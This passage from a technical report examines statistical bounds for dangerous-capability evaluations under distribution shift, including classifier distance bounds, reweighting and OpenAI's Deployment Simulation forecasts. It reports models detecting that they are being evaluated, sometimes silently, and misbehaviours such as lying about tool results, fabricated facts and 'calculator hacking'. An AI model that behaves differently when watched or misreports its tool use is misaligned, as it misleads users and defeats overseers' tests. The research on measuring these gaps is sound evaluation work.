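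Their model divides the target distribution into $m$ equally likely pieces and multiplies the probability of each by an independent positive random weight $W$. Each dataset comes from one such reweighting, and the reweightings of different datasets may be correlated. When there are many pieces and large samples, the average of any quantity $\phi$ in a dataset differs from its target value by an approximately normal amount with variance

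$$\tau^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi),\qquad \tau^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m\,\mathrm{E}[W]^2}.$$

Because $\tau$ is the same for every $\phi$, an evaluator could estimate it from easily observed quantities, such as the share of tasks in each language, and apply it to the share of scores above a threshold.

A random shift can have a large divergence and still change coverage only slightly. Suppose there are 100 pieces and $\tau$ is 0.1. The chi-square divergence is then about 0.5, and the worst shift of that size would lower the coverage of a 90% bound to 60%. Under the random model, the change in coverage has a standard deviation of only three percentage points, because most of the changes in frequency cancel out. In general, with $m$ pieces, the worst shift changes coverage by about $\sqrt m$ times as much as a typical random shift.

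Jeong and Rothenhäusler illustrate the model with gene activity in 44 human tissues. They take brain cortex as the target and estimate how much weight to give each of four other tissues when approximating it. A neighbouring part of the cortex gets 0.78, the cerebellum 0.17, and two kinds of fat tissue almost nothing. Similar weights could show which existing evaluation suites are most relevant to a deployment, but calculating them requires a sample of inputs from that deployment, which the evaluation data alone can't provide.

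An earlier paper, *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022), makes do with one dataset. It takes several estimates of the same quantity, for instance from different subgroups, and measures how much they disagree. The spread includes both sampling error and random shift, so an interval based on it allows for both. For $K$ uncorrelated estimates of equal precision, with standard deviation $s$, the interval is the familiar

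$$\text{mean}\ \pm\ t_{K-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K},$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is the critical value of the t-distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

Suppose a developer checks the bound of 0.42 on five cyber suites and gets coverage of 95%, 91%, 90%, 86% and 83%. The mean is 89%, the standard deviation is 4.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 95%. This interval is for coverage on the common target that all five suites imperfectly represent. If deployment is another random variation on that target, the interval must be wider, and its lower end falls to about 75%.

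The method requires the estimates to agree when there is neither sampling error nor shift. If they disagree for another reason, such as one suite being deliberately harder, the interval widens, which is fairly harmless. Shared errors are more serious because they don't widen the interval. For example, five suites that all omit attacks on medical devices would still agree closely about everything else. *Calibrated inference* opens with the warning that if one study is biased and others copy its approach, all of them may be wrong in the same way.

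Good evidence supports the random model where people try to repeat the same study. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 psychology studies at 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they used the result at one to predict the result at the other. Intervals that ignored differences between sites fell short of their 95% coverage target, even though the laboratories followed the same protocol as closely as they could. Adjusting for participants' age, sex, education, income and politics didn't fix this, and sometimes made coverage worse.

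Using the visible differences to predict the size of the invisible ones did help. Jin and colleagues measured the shift in participants' characteristics and the remaining shift in outcomes, each in units of its own standard deviation. The outcome shift was usually smaller. Intervals that used the visible shift as an upper limit on the outcome shift kept their coverage. Worst-case intervals also reached the target when the researchers set the radius from the data, but they were much wider.

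This is a promising way to estimate a radius for ordinary customers, whose sessions differ from the suite for many unrelated reasons. However, the results concern average effects, while a bound on dangerous capabilities depends on rare high scores. Jin and colleagues also limit their interpretation to data that people collect "naturally", with no adversarial pattern. They say the model may be inappropriate if one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people, and a test team differs from criminal customers at least as much as those two groups differ.

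### What the suite's authors left out

In both the remade image sets and the psychology studies, the people producing the new data were trying to follow the original procedure. Someone planning an attack has no reason to follow a benchmark's procedure, and may look for tasks on which the model does unusually well. So those experiments are better evidence for a minimum radius than for a sufficient one. Coverage can fall by seven to ten percentage points even when a procedure is repeated faithfully, so it could fall much further when the procedure is ignored.

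Both algorithms also depend only on features that vary within the suite. Suppose the model ran all 300 tasks without a debugger. Then no subset differs in debugger access, and the regression can't estimate its effect. The estimated radius would be the same whether a debugger is useless or turns most failures into complete attacks.

A developer can fix some omissions of this sort by varying the setup, but only those that someone has thought of. For example, the developer can run each task with and without the debugger, with a small and a large token budget, and with and without expert hints, and record each setting as a measured feature. The evaluator can then set a bound directly for the most capable setup and use the ball to cover the differences that remain unknown.

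Estimating the radius from internal variation also gives teams an incentive to write narrow suites. A team that writes 300 very similar tasks will find small differences between groups and report a small radius, while a team that includes strange tasks, several languages and a range of tools will find large differences and report a large radius, even though its suite is probably closer to real use. A regulator that rewarded low bounds would therefore reward narrow suites. It could reduce the problem by specifying the groups and the value of $\delta$ in advance, and by asking for a second suite from people who haven't seen the first. If the robust bound from the first suite covered clearly less than 90% of the second, that would show before deployment that the radius was too small.

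## Setting the radius from samples of real prompts

A developer that already runs a chatbot or a coding agent has logs of users' requests, which may include kinds of request that the suite doesn't cover. These requests usually don't have scores, because nobody has written milestones for them and grading them would take an expert's time. An evaluator can still measure how far the logged prompts are from the suite's prompts. This distance can show that a radius is too small, but it can't show that a radius is large enough.

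### What a classifier reveals about distance

An evaluator can mix suite prompts with real ones and train a classifier to tell them apart. If both came from the same distribution, the classifier could do no better than guess, so accuracy above chance is evidence of distance between the two distributions.

For total variation, the link is exact. Let $P_0$ and $P$ be the distributions of suite prompts and real prompts, and let $R$ be the set of prompts that the classifier labels "real". Turning $P_0$ into $P$ means moving at least $P(R)-P_0(R)$ of the probability into $R$, so the total variation can't be smaller than that. $P(R)$ is the share of real prompts that the classifier gets right, and $1-P_0(R)$ is the share of suite prompts that it gets right. The average of these two shares is the balanced accuracy $a$, which gives

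$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P)\;\ge\;P(R)-P_0(R)\;=\;2a-1.$$

A classifier that correctly labels 85% of suite prompts and 80% of real ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.825, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.65. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same inequality from the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on an equal mix of samples from the two distributions, which is $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. The paper uses the inequality to check how closely synthetic images match real ones.

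Many studies report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of balanced accuracy. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random real prompt as more "real" than a random suite prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give a formula that links it to total variation. Write $t$ for the total variation. At any cutoff, let $x$ be the share of suite prompts that the classifier wrongly labels "real". By the inequality above, it labels at most a share $x+t$ of the real prompts correctly, and never more than all of them. The AUC, here $A$, is the area under this curve as $x$ runs from 0 to 1, so

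$$A\;\le\;\int_0^{1-t}(x+t)\,dx+t\;=\;1-\frac{(1-t)^2}{2}.$$

Solving for $t$ gives

$$t\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

An AUC of 0.8 therefore implies a total variation distance of at least 0.37. Chakraborty and colleagues focused on the other direction, where a small distance between human and machine text makes a single passage hard to classify. They also show that the distance approaches 1 as a detector collects more independent passages from the same source. Similarly, whole sessions are usually easier to tell apart than single prompts.

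The evaluator has to measure accuracy on prompts that the classifier hasn't seen in training, and to allow for sampling error. With $m$ such suite prompts and $n$ such real ones, and accuracies $a_0$ and $a_1$ on them, Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give the 95% lower limit

$$a_0+a_1-1-1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_0(1-a_0)}{m}+\frac{a_1(1-a_1)}{n}},$$

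which is valid for large samples. If the evaluator trains on half of the 300 tasks and tests on the other 150 and on 1,500 real prompts, the accuracies above give a limit of 0.60 instead of 0.65.

The usual cutoff, a predicted probability of 0.5, can miss a small group of unusual users. Michel and Näf simulated two samples of 10,000 cases, with about 1% of the second sample drawn from a different distribution. At a cutoff of 0.5, their classifier showed no significant difference between the samples. At 0.7, it flagged 75 cases from the second sample and only 13 from the first, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. An evaluator searching customer logs for a few attackers should therefore try a range of cutoffs, using the version of the limit that Michel and Näf built for this purpose.

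None of this gives an upper limit. A classifier may fail because it doesn't use the feature that matters, such as whether a prompt contains a working password.

### Telling tests from real use

Language models can act as the classifier. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to work on a task. These AUCs imply total variation distances of at least 0.42 and 0.68 between the evaluation and deployment transcripts.

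*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and tests, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from public records of real use. Each of 12 judge models answered up to five questions about each transcript, chosen for that judge from a list of 20, such as whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. A transcript's score was the share of answers pointing to "evaluation". The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues collected new evaluation transcripts from each model, so the judges didn't all see the same transcripts, and each AUC gives a bound for that judge's own set. For Opus 4.6, the bound is 0.53. The newest model in each of the three companies' model families had the highest AUC, so later models may well give higher bounds.

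Asking a model directly whether it is looking at a test could bias its answers. This does little harm to a lower bound, because the inequality holds for any classifier and the AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the transcripts. If the model rated tests it could recognize as real use, the AUC would fall, and the bound would be looser but still correct.

A more serious difficulty is that the transcripts contain the models' replies as well as the users' prompts. The replies would add nothing to the distance if one model had answered every prompt in a single exchange, but several models wrote the replies in the deployment transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts from real use, and found that which model wrote the replies explained 11% of the variation in scores. Every judge rated the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Replacing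 the last few messages with the judge's own didn't remove the effect. So some of the 0.53 may be a distance between writing styles. An evaluator who wants a radius for prompts should show the classifier only the users' messages.

The 0.53 also comes from comparing a mix of benchmarks, many unrelated to dangerous capabilities, with a public collection of prompts that is unlikely to match any one company's traffic. The distance between 300 cyberattack tasks and a general chatbot's traffic is probably close to 1, since few customers ask for anything like those tasks.

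### What these distances do to the bound

A 90% bound is vacuous once the total variation radius reaches 0.10, and at 0.53 even a 50% bound is vacuous. Even a weak classifier can imply a radius this large, since a balanced accuracy of 0.55 or an AUC of 0.60 implies a total variation of about 0.10. A balanced accuracy of 0.505 or an AUC of 0.51 is enough to make a 99% bound vacuous, and prompt length might separate the suite's prompts from real ones that well. In practice, a total variation ball around a suite's prompts is useless at any coverage level a developer is likely to want.

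The other balls don't offer much relief. For the set $R$, the chi-square divergence is at least

$$\frac{\big(P(R)-P_0(R)\big)^2}{2P_0(R)\big(1-P_0(R)\big)}\;\ge\;2\big(P(R)-P_0(R)\big)^2,$$

so a total variation of $t$ implies a chi-square divergence of at least $2t^2$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives the same minimum for KL. An AUC of 0.8 thus requires a radius of at least 0.27 for either. In the 300-task example, this makes the KL bound vacuous and raises the chi-square bound from 0.42 to 0.79, just under the alarm level of 0.80. An AUC of 0.89 requires at least 0.56, which raises the chi-square bound to 0.88.

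Coverage depends on scores, though, and the score distributions can be much closer than the prompt distributions. Suppose every suite task opens with the same paragraph of instructions, which no real user types. A classifier will perfectly separate suite prompts from real ones, and the total variation distance between the prompt distributions will be 1, even if the model makes just as much progress on both.

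But unlabelled prompts can't show that the scores are close. Suppose the evaluator knows the prompt distance is at least 0.53. The score distance can't be larger than the prompt distance, but it could still be nearly 0 or nearly 1. As Kaur points out, a clean test result puts no limit on harm in deployment without an assumption connecting the two.

### Measured gaps between prompts and their effects

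None of the figures from Kaur's comparison of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with real chatbot queries can be converted into a radius either. The threefold gap in similarity was about the same whether Kaur measured it by shared words or by embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. Part of this gap may come from the variety of the real queries, since queries from two random customers also have little in common. On other distance measures, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries.

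In a larger study, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) looked at effects as well as distances. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million queries that is often used in place of private traffic. They divided the English prompts by month, by type of user (how early people joined and how heavily they used the service) and by location. This gave them 192 settings in which the training prompts differed from the test prompts.

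Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned each of three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. In each setting, they compared a model trained on one group's prompts with a model trained on prompts from the same group as the test prompts. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answers. Seegmiller and Preum also measured the distance between training and test prompts with MAUVE, which is near 1 for indistinguishable collections of text and near 0 for very different ones. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

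| Difference between training and test prompts | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Changing the location moved the prompts much further than changing the user type, yet the loss rates were almost the same. Prompts from different months were further apart than prompts from different types of user, but the losses were half as large. The month comparisons are milder partly by design, because the rival trained on all months up to the test month, including the ones its opponent had seen. Within those comparisons, both distance and losses rose as the gap in time grew. So prompt distance may help predict the effect of a larger shift of the same kind, but it seems a poor guide to which kind of shift does damage.

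The average loss rate across the three rows, 73%, is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost, not a 73% drop in performance. The study also changed the training data, whereas an evaluator keeps the model fixed and changes the tasks. The study therefore doesn't estimate how much a capability score would change between a test suite and real use.

### Reweighting the suite

If the evaluator can estimate which prompts are more common in deployment, there may be no need to guard against every shift of the same size. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for the estimated shift by giving more weight to the calibration scores of prompts that are more common in deployment. As before, $w(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in deployment divided by its probability under the suite's distribution. For a new prompt $x$, the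 score of task $i$ gets the weight

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

and the remaining weight, $w(x)$ over the same total, goes to the highest possible score. The bound is the lowest score with at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight at or below it. If all the ratios are 1, this is the ordinary conformal bound.

In the earlier case, the 100 shortest of the 300 tasks account for 20 of the 29 scores above 0.42. Suppose short tasks make up two thirds of the real requests in the logs. Each short task then gets a ratio of 2 and each longer one a ratio of 0.5, and the ratios add up to 300. The ratios for the scores above 0.42 add up to 20 × 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 44.5, or about 15% of the total, so the ordinary bound of 0.42 is too low. If 12 of the 18 scores above 0.52 come from short tasks, the ratios for those 18 scores add up to 12 × 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 27, or 9%. Including the new prompt's weight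 raises this to at most 9.6%, so a bound of 0.52 is high enough.

A chi-square ball would need a radius of 0.25 to contain this shift, and its bound would be 0.79. Reweighting does much better because it corrects for one known shift instead of the worst shift of that size. The price is some precision. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common approximation for the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

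which is 200 here.

The guarantee requires a given prompt to produce the same distribution of scores in deployment as in testing. This condition fails if real users have better tools or more skill than the testers. Ai and Ren's method is designed for that situation. It reweights the prompts and puts a ball around the distribution of outcomes.

The evaluator also needs the ratios, which Tibshirani and colleagues estimate with the kind of classifier described above. If it gives prompt $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$ of being real, then $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$ is proportional to the estimated ratio, and the constant cancels out. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with a 90% target and an artificial shift in the inputs. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% on average. Coverage rose to 90.8% with the true ratios and to 91.0% with estimated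 ones. The test was favorable because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the form that one of the two classifiers assumed. Even so, the other classifier sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of coming from the shifted data, which implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 0.99.

A classifier would routinely separate suite prompts from real ones almost perfectly, giving nearly every real prompt an enormous ratio and the suite's prompts ratios near zero. Reweighting therefore works worst when the distance between the suite and real use is largest. With 300 tasks whose ratios average 1, any new prompt with a ratio above about 33 takes more than 10% of the total weight and gets a vacuous 90% bound. This is inconvenient but reasonable, since the suite contains almost nothing like that prompt.

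### Reweighting by meaning

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* makes the method usable for text with two changes. It replaces each prompt with an embedding of 384 numbers and estimates the ratios from those. It also gives every new prompt the same weight, the largest ratio among the calibration prompts. All prompts from the new domain therefore share one bound, and a 90% bound is never vacuous if the effective sample size is at least 81.

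The experiment tested 16 open-weight models on MMLU questions from 17 subjects. For each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects, the researchers calibrated on one subject and tested on the other, with a target coverage of 90%. With standard conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs fell short. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls rarer, but it also made the lists of candidate answers modestly longer. It helped most where standard coverage was worst and made little difference where coverage was already adequate.

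Under the accompanying theorem, coverage can fall below the target by an amount that depends on how much the distribution of scores shifts. A large change in the prompts doesn't reduce coverage if that distribution stays the same. The evaluator can't calculate the possible shortfall without grades from the new domain. The paper bounds it by the distance between embeddings, assuming that prompts with similar meanings produce similar distributions of scores. This assumption is plausible for exam questions but much less so for attacks, where a single password can change the outcome.

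The fixed weight is also a questionable choice for safety work, because it gives a prompt unlike anything in the suite the same bound as a familiar one. For a dangerous-capability claim, a vacuous bound on an unfamiliar prompt is a useful warning. The fixed weight removes that warning by avoiding vacuous bounds, which the paper describes as valid but too conservative to be useful.

### Bounding the loss without grades

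Correia and Louizos try to measure the loss of coverage itself from unlabelled data, in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. They consider the gap between coverage on the calibration distribution and coverage on the new one, averaged over all miss rates from 0 to 1. This average is at most

$$\int p(s)\,\big|F_0(s)-F(s)\big|\,ds,$$

where $p$ is the density of the calibration scores, and $F_0(s)$ and $F(s)$ are the shares of calibration scores and new scores at or below $s$. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost, supplies a looser version based on how far the scores have to move on average.

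Without grades, $F$ is unknown. For an image classifier, however, we can compute the score of every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. Correia and Louizos use these extremes to enclose $F$ between two known curves, which gives a bound that needs no labels. They then choose weights for the calibration cases that minimize the bound.

Correia and Louizos tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately degraded photographs, with 300 labelled calibration images, 300 unlabelled new ones and a 90% target. The new weights raised coverage from 79% to 93% at the mildest level of damage and from 30% to 75% at the most severe. A second version bounds $F$ more tightly but doesn't guarantee that the true curve lies within the bounds. It reached 84% coverage at the most severe level, with lists averaging 266 of the 1,000 possible labels. Using ratios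 estimated with a classifier gave only 48% coverage there. When there is little or no shift, the new weights can give worse coverage than leaving the calibration data unweighted, so Correia and Louizos advise checking for a shift first.

The method is of little use for milestone scores. An ungraded attempt could score anywhere from 0 to 1, so the two enclosing curves are as far apart as possible. The label-free bound on the average loss of coverage is therefore 1, which rules nothing out. The average loss over all miss rates can also be small even when the loss at the 90% level is large.

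An evaluator can narrow the range by looking at what a prompt asks for. A model asked to correct the spelling in a cover letter can't complete much of a cyberattack, so the score for that prompt has a low ceiling. If 95% of the prompts in a log had ceilings of 0.42 or less, at most 5% of those sessions could exceed the 300-task bound, and the evaluator wouldn't need a radius. This holds only if the ceilings are right, and some will be wrong because people disguise their requests.

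Grading a few real prompts would be more informative than any of these methods. If an evaluator runs the model on 29 prompts drawn at random from the log and every attempt scores 0.42 or less, then with 95% confidence at least 90% of attempts on such prompts would score 0.42 or less. This holds no matter how much the prompts differ from those in the suite, as long as real users are no better than the evaluator at getting high-scoring results from the model. A claim about attackers would require 29 prompts drawn from attackers.

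## Setting the radius from past releases

A developer that has released several models can compare its forecasts of how each would behave in real use with what it measured after release. The errors reflect every cause at once, including new users, new tools and faults in the test setup. If the next release resembles the earlier ones, the evaluator can use those errors as calibration data for the next forecast, just as it uses task scores to set a bound for the next task.

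### How Deployment Simulation works

The most detailed published comparison of this kind seems to be the one by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
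2. Have the candidate model write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write a fixed grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour and have another model grade the replies. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model.

For example, the researchers forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of disallowed content (such as help with violent crime) and misaligned actions (such as inventing a tool's results). The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers forecast each category for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave 60 pairs of a forecast and an outcome.

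Of the 60 forecasts, only the 20 for GPT-5.4 were blind, and the other 40 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of blind forecasts on March 6, before the release, then improved its software and registered a new set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How close the forecasts came

Across the 60 pairs, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

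The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast of no change since GPT-5.2.

Predicting which rates will rise and which will fall is a harder test of the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on the nine categories of disallowed content for which both kinds of test exist. Of the 13 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts did so for seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in the extremism category, where no model had given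 an unsafe answer to any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a direction.

The simulation did not beat the assumption of no change overall. The researchers scored both by how improbable they made the observed counts for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Three categories account for most of the result:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
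|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It predicted a large fall in the rate of fabricated facts, but the rate rose. Its forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

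Where rates moved by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was closer than the assumption of no change in only three of nine categories, but where they moved more it was closer in eight of 11. The second group matters more to a developer worried about surprises. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so there was no earlier rate to predict it from. Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but it's a single case of a fairly common behaviour.

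### Replay errors and prompt shift

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Write $r(5.4\to5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in real use. Then

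$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of the change in prompts, because both of its rates use the same model and replay software. The second factor is the replay error. The two effects can partly cancel each other.

The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a later check in which GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and most errors were small enough to be noise.

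This affects the choice of ball, because a ball around the prompts would have covered only the first factor, even with the right radius. A dangerous-capability suite can also have replay errors, for instance if its simulated network responds differently from a real one.

The effect of prompts may not stay small either. The three releases were successive versions of one product, and the researchers caution that their results are not evidence of robustness to a step-change in capability. Even within one deployment, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during that time. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might have been better.

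### Simulated traffic and recognizable tests

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests, which matters if models behave differently when they detect one. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional evaluations. The total variation distance between the traditional evaluations and real traffic is therefore at least 0.93, by the classifier inequality.

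The researchers also found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of transcripts from a set of tests for scheming.

The advantage is smaller for newer models working as agents. Agents are hard to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls and an unreleased model shouldn't have access to live systems. OpenAI therefore gives another language model a copy of the code and the original transcript, and has it imitate the tools' responses. In tests with about 120,000 internal coding tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a judge shown a real and a simulated transcript picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitating model had neither the code nor the original transcript, the figure was 11.6%.

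OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The judge picked Astra's simulated transcripts as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of them. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, and 0.76% for the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra's transcripts had 34 flags for serious misalignment and Sol's had 73. A similar gap remained without the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, but models can also detect a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

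### Forecasts from public conversations

Because outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The average error across the three releases was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, slightly better than chance.

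*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The log-scale correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The six categories Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, had errors about 37 times as large as the rest. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats, so it has little in common with the long tool-using sessions in which a cyberattack would take place.

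### A conformal bound over releases

To turn past errors into a bound, divide each outcome by its forecast. For release $i$ and category $c$, let

$$E_{ic}=\frac{\text{rate in real use}}{\text{forecast rate}},\qquad A_i=\max_c E_{ic}.$$

$A_i$ is the largest factor by which any rate in release $i$ exceeded its forecast. Overestimates don't count, because the concern is that misbehaviour will be more common than expected. The split conformal method then uses whole releases instead of tasks. With $m$ past releases, the multiplier $b$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$-th smallest $A_i$. If the releases are exchangeable, every rate for the next release will be at most $b$ times its forecast with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

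For the nine categories of disallowed content, the figures that Williams and colleagues published for each release give these values:

| Release | Category with the worst underestimate | Forecast per 100,000 | Real use per 100,000 | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Sexual content involving minors | 4.6 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 24.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

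The largest value is 4.0, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 for the next release would become a bound of 40 per 100,000. Some of the errors are probably counting noise, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 means very few flagged replies, but a new forecast for a rare behaviour would be just as noisy.

The bound of 40 holds with a probability of only 75%, because the next release has up to a one in four chance of having the largest error of the four. In general, $m$ releases support coverage of at most

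$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

A 90% bound therefore requires at least nine releases, just as it requires nine tasks or nine suites, and a 95% bound requires nineteen. If only blind forecasts count, GPT-5.4 is the only usable release, and the highest level a bound can reach is 50%.

Including all 20 categories raises the multiplier to at least 21 because of the calculator hacking category, and the coverage is still 75%. An evaluator who dropped that category after seeing the result would lose the guarantee, so evaluators have to fix the list of categories in advance.

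### Why 60 pairs are not 60 releases

All 20 ratios from one release depend on the same software, sample of users and model, so one fault can affect them all. This is a problem for ranking all 60 ratios together and using the largest as a bound with 60/61, or 98.4%, coverage, because that figure relies on the ratios being exchangeable with the next one.

Suppose exactly one of four releases has a fault that makes every forecast ten times too low, with each equally likely to be the faulty one. There is a 25% chance that it is the fourth. In that case, all 60 ratios from the first three releases are close to 1, so the pooled bound looks tight and well supported, but all 20 forecasts for the fourth release fail together. The real coverage is therefore 75%, and tracking 200 categories instead of 20 wouldn't change it.

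Lee and colleagues' method for tasks grouped in families leads to the same limit, even for a claim about a single category. With three releases of 20 categories each, the 90% bound would be the score in position 0.9 × 4 × 20 = 72, but there are only 60 scores.

Errors also repeat from one release to the next. Real harassment rates were 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 times the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. That looks like a steady bias in the method, which OpenAI could correct by multiplying future harassment forecasts by about 1.8. But it also means the three ratios are closer to one independent observation about harassment than to three.

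Waiting for more releases is slow. OpenAI released a new main model about every two months from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to Astra in September 2026. At that pace, nine releases take a year and a half and nineteen take more than three years. By then, the earliest models would hardly be comparable with the newest.

Changes in the forecasting software can break the sequence much sooner. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. Three months later, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, but OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the new software. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in measurement. OpenAI also said it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because the software had changed so much, so that release added nothing to the calibration data.

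Improving the forecasting software can even make a particular forecast worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card gave an estimate equivalent to about 47 harassment violations per 100,000. The improved software lowered this to 36.5, further from the measured rate of 63.4. A developer that wants a usable record should keep a frozen copy of each version of the software and rerun it on later releases, so that at least one series of errors remains comparable.

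Acting on a forecast also affects the record. If a developer sees a high forecast and fixes the problem before release, the real rate will be low and the forecast will look too cautious. Later multipliers will then be too small for a problem that the developer doesn't fix. Developers can avoid this by making a new forecast after every fix and comparing only the latest one with the outcome.

### From chat misbehaviour to dangerous capabilities

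None of these 60 pairs measures dangerous capability. A misbehaviour rate is how often a model gives a bad reply in ordinary use, not how far it can get on a hard task. A model that refuses nearly every request for help with a cyberattack will have a low rate, regardless of what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, whereas an attack may take hundreds of steps.

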